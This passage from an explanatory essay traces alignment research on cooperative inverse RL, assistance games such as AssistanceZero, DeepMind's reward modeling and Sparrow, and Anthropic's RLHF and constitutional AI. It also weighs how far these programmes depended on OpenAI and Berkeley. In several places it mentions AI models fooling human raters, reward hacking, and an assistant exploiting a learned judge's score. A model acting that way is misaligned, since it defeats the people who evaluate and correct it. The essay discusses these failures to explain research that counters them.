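*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) argues that inverse RL has two flaws as an approach to alignment. The first is that a robot that adopts a person's reward as its own might learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to fetch it for the person. The second is that inverse RL assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching. Someone making coffee as efficiently as possible would not show the robot where the spare beans are or explain what to do if the pot boils dry.

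They therefore described the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from what the human does, and the human has a reason to teach the robot because they share the reward.

Their office-supplies example shows how teaching arises. A person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the person would do best on her own by making two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$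 is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that assumed she was only maximizing the value of her own two items would misread that choice.

The researchers also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Robots learned the reward better from demonstrations designed to be informative than from those of an expert who simply sought the highest reward. The paper ends by recommending that designers build machines that come to the right purpose as they learn, rather than putting a specific purpose into them.

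Solving these games was very hard because the robot had to plan for every possible goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the required computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows the goal. A related 2017 method, inverse reward design, treated the hand-written reward only as evidence about what the designer wanted. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this reduced reward hacking in experiments.

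### AssistanceZero and the case against a fixed reward

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan but not Abbeel, proposed them as a replacement for RLHF. The group's main objection to RLHF is that it rewards approval, so a model can gain by fooling its raters. An assistance game removes this incentive because the reward depends on whether the person's actual goal has been met.

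Laidlaw and colleagues also object that RLHF treats each answer separately and gives the model little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. A clarifying question may get a low rating even if it would lead to a much better conversation. An assistant that has to work out the user's goal over many turns benefits from asking such questions.

They tested the idea in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong change loses 1.

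PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but not when it had to guess the plan. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. One part of its network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search uses these predictions to choose actions. The table shows results with a simulated human builder on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

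| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one block in a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

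The experiment supports assistance games more than it counts against RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The researchers also had the plans, so the true reward was available during training. For a chatbot, they propose having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. But the judging model's score would again be learned, and the assistant might learn to exploit it. They also suggest hidden software tests, which would be harder to fool but cover far fewer tasks.

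Others working on assistance doubt that a machine should infer a reward at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward can lead to directly harmful behavior. Its method instead has the machine increase people's ability to influence what happens.

The theory is still at an early stage. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over time, the algorithms reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible joint performance. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The researchers also proved that no practical algorithm can guarantee a better percentage.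 Michael Jordan, who had co-written TRPO and GAE with Schulman, was a co-author.

### DeepMind's reward modeling

DeepMind had worked on feedback training since the 2017 study. In November 2018 Jan Leike, who had coauthored that study, published a research agenda with five coauthors, "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling". It divided alignment into learning what the user wants, done by a reward model, and learning how to achieve it, done by any suitable RL algorithm.

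In the agenda, Leike and his coauthors also proposed recursive reward modeling, a way to handle tasks that people can't judge unaided. Developers would first train assistants on easier tasks and then use them to help people judge the harder one. To help someone judge a fantasy novel, one assistant might summarize the plot, another check the grammar and a third look for inconsistencies in the characters. Recursive reward modeling has much the same purpose as Christiano's iterated amplification and Irving's debate.

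DeepMind's experiments relied little on Berkeley's algorithms. In 2018, Leike and others at DeepMind, with Amodei and Irving, published a follow-up to the Atari study that combined human comparisons with demonstrations. It used a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. DeepMind trained Sparrow, its 2022 chatbot, with A2C, the company's own policy-gradient method. Raters compared Sparrow's answers and also judged whether they broke particular rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice. A second reward model learned to predict these violations. Ray and colleagues had recommended a similar division into rewards and costs, but DeepMind combined the scores instead of setting a limit.

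DeepMind's program was less clearly independent of OpenAI's staff. Irving, who had set up OpenAI's language-model team, moved to DeepMind and was a senior author of the Sparrow paper. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead InstructGPT. DeepMind had some ties to Berkeley too. Schulman had been an intern at DeepMind, and Rohin Shah, who had written a paper with Abbeel and Dragan on inferring people's preferences, joined its safety researchers after the 2018 agenda came out. None of this suggests that Berkeley's graduates started DeepMind's program.

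### Anthropic's RLHF and constitutional AI

Anthropic depended much more on OpenAI, as its founders included Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both co-written OpenAI's 2017 and 2019 studies of human feedback. In April 2022 the company described its assistant in "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". In some conversations, people chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, so that training could steer the model away from it. Anthropic trained a reward model on both kinds of comparison and then optimized the assistant with PPO.

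The company's "Constitutional AI" paper followed in December. In its method, a model first criticizes its own harmful answers according to written principles and rewrites them, and developers train it to imitate the improved answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human judgments about harm in training the reward model. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. The RL stage is much the same as in Anthropic's earlier work.

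Constitutional AI therefore changed the source of the judgments but kept the method of turning them into a reward. It also shows that a developer who prefers written rules to ratings can still use RL. Schulman worked on neither paper and joined Anthropic two years later, when its feedback program was well established.

### How much these comparisons can establish

The cases differ in their algorithms and in their ties to Abbeel's lab and to the people who began feedback training at OpenAI.

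| Program | Researchers from Abbeel's lab | Main algorithm | Tie to OpenAI's early feedback team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse RL, 2016 | Abbeel | Inference and planning | None |
| Constrained policy optimization, 2017 | Achiam and Abbeel | Modified TRPO | None in the original paper |
| DeepMind's second Atari study, 2018 | None known | Deep Q-learning | Amodei and Irving |
| Sparrow, 2022 | None known | A2C | Irving |
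| Anthropic's assistants, 2022 | None known | PPO | Amodei, Brown and others |

Training in Abbeel's lab evidently did not determine which safety problem a researcher chose or how they tried to solve it. Achiam had the same algorithmic background as Schulman's group and worked at OpenAI, but he spent years on cost limits. Abbeel supported both Berkeley programs. Researchers in both, like those working on RLHF, describe good behavior as the solution to an optimization problem, with a reward to maximize and perhaps a cost to limit. This is some evidence that RL influenced how researchers state the problem, though they could have learned this habit in any RL lab.

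DeepMind's work shows that developers could train both game-playing agents and a chatbot on human judgments without TRPO or PPO. Anthropic's work is much weaker evidence of independence, because people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI brought the method with them, including Schulman's PPO algorithm.

We can't tell from these cases whether feedback training would have developed without OpenAI. Leike, Amodei and Brown all co-wrote the 2017 study, and together they link it to the later programs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the three companies share a method and several of its inventors, they are closer to one case than to three. A better test would be a lab that scaled up learning from human judgments without hiring any of these people or reading their papers. The nearest examples are Knox and Stone's TAMER and the early work on preferences by Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues.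 Both were developed without OpenAI, but neither reached the scale of a chatbot.
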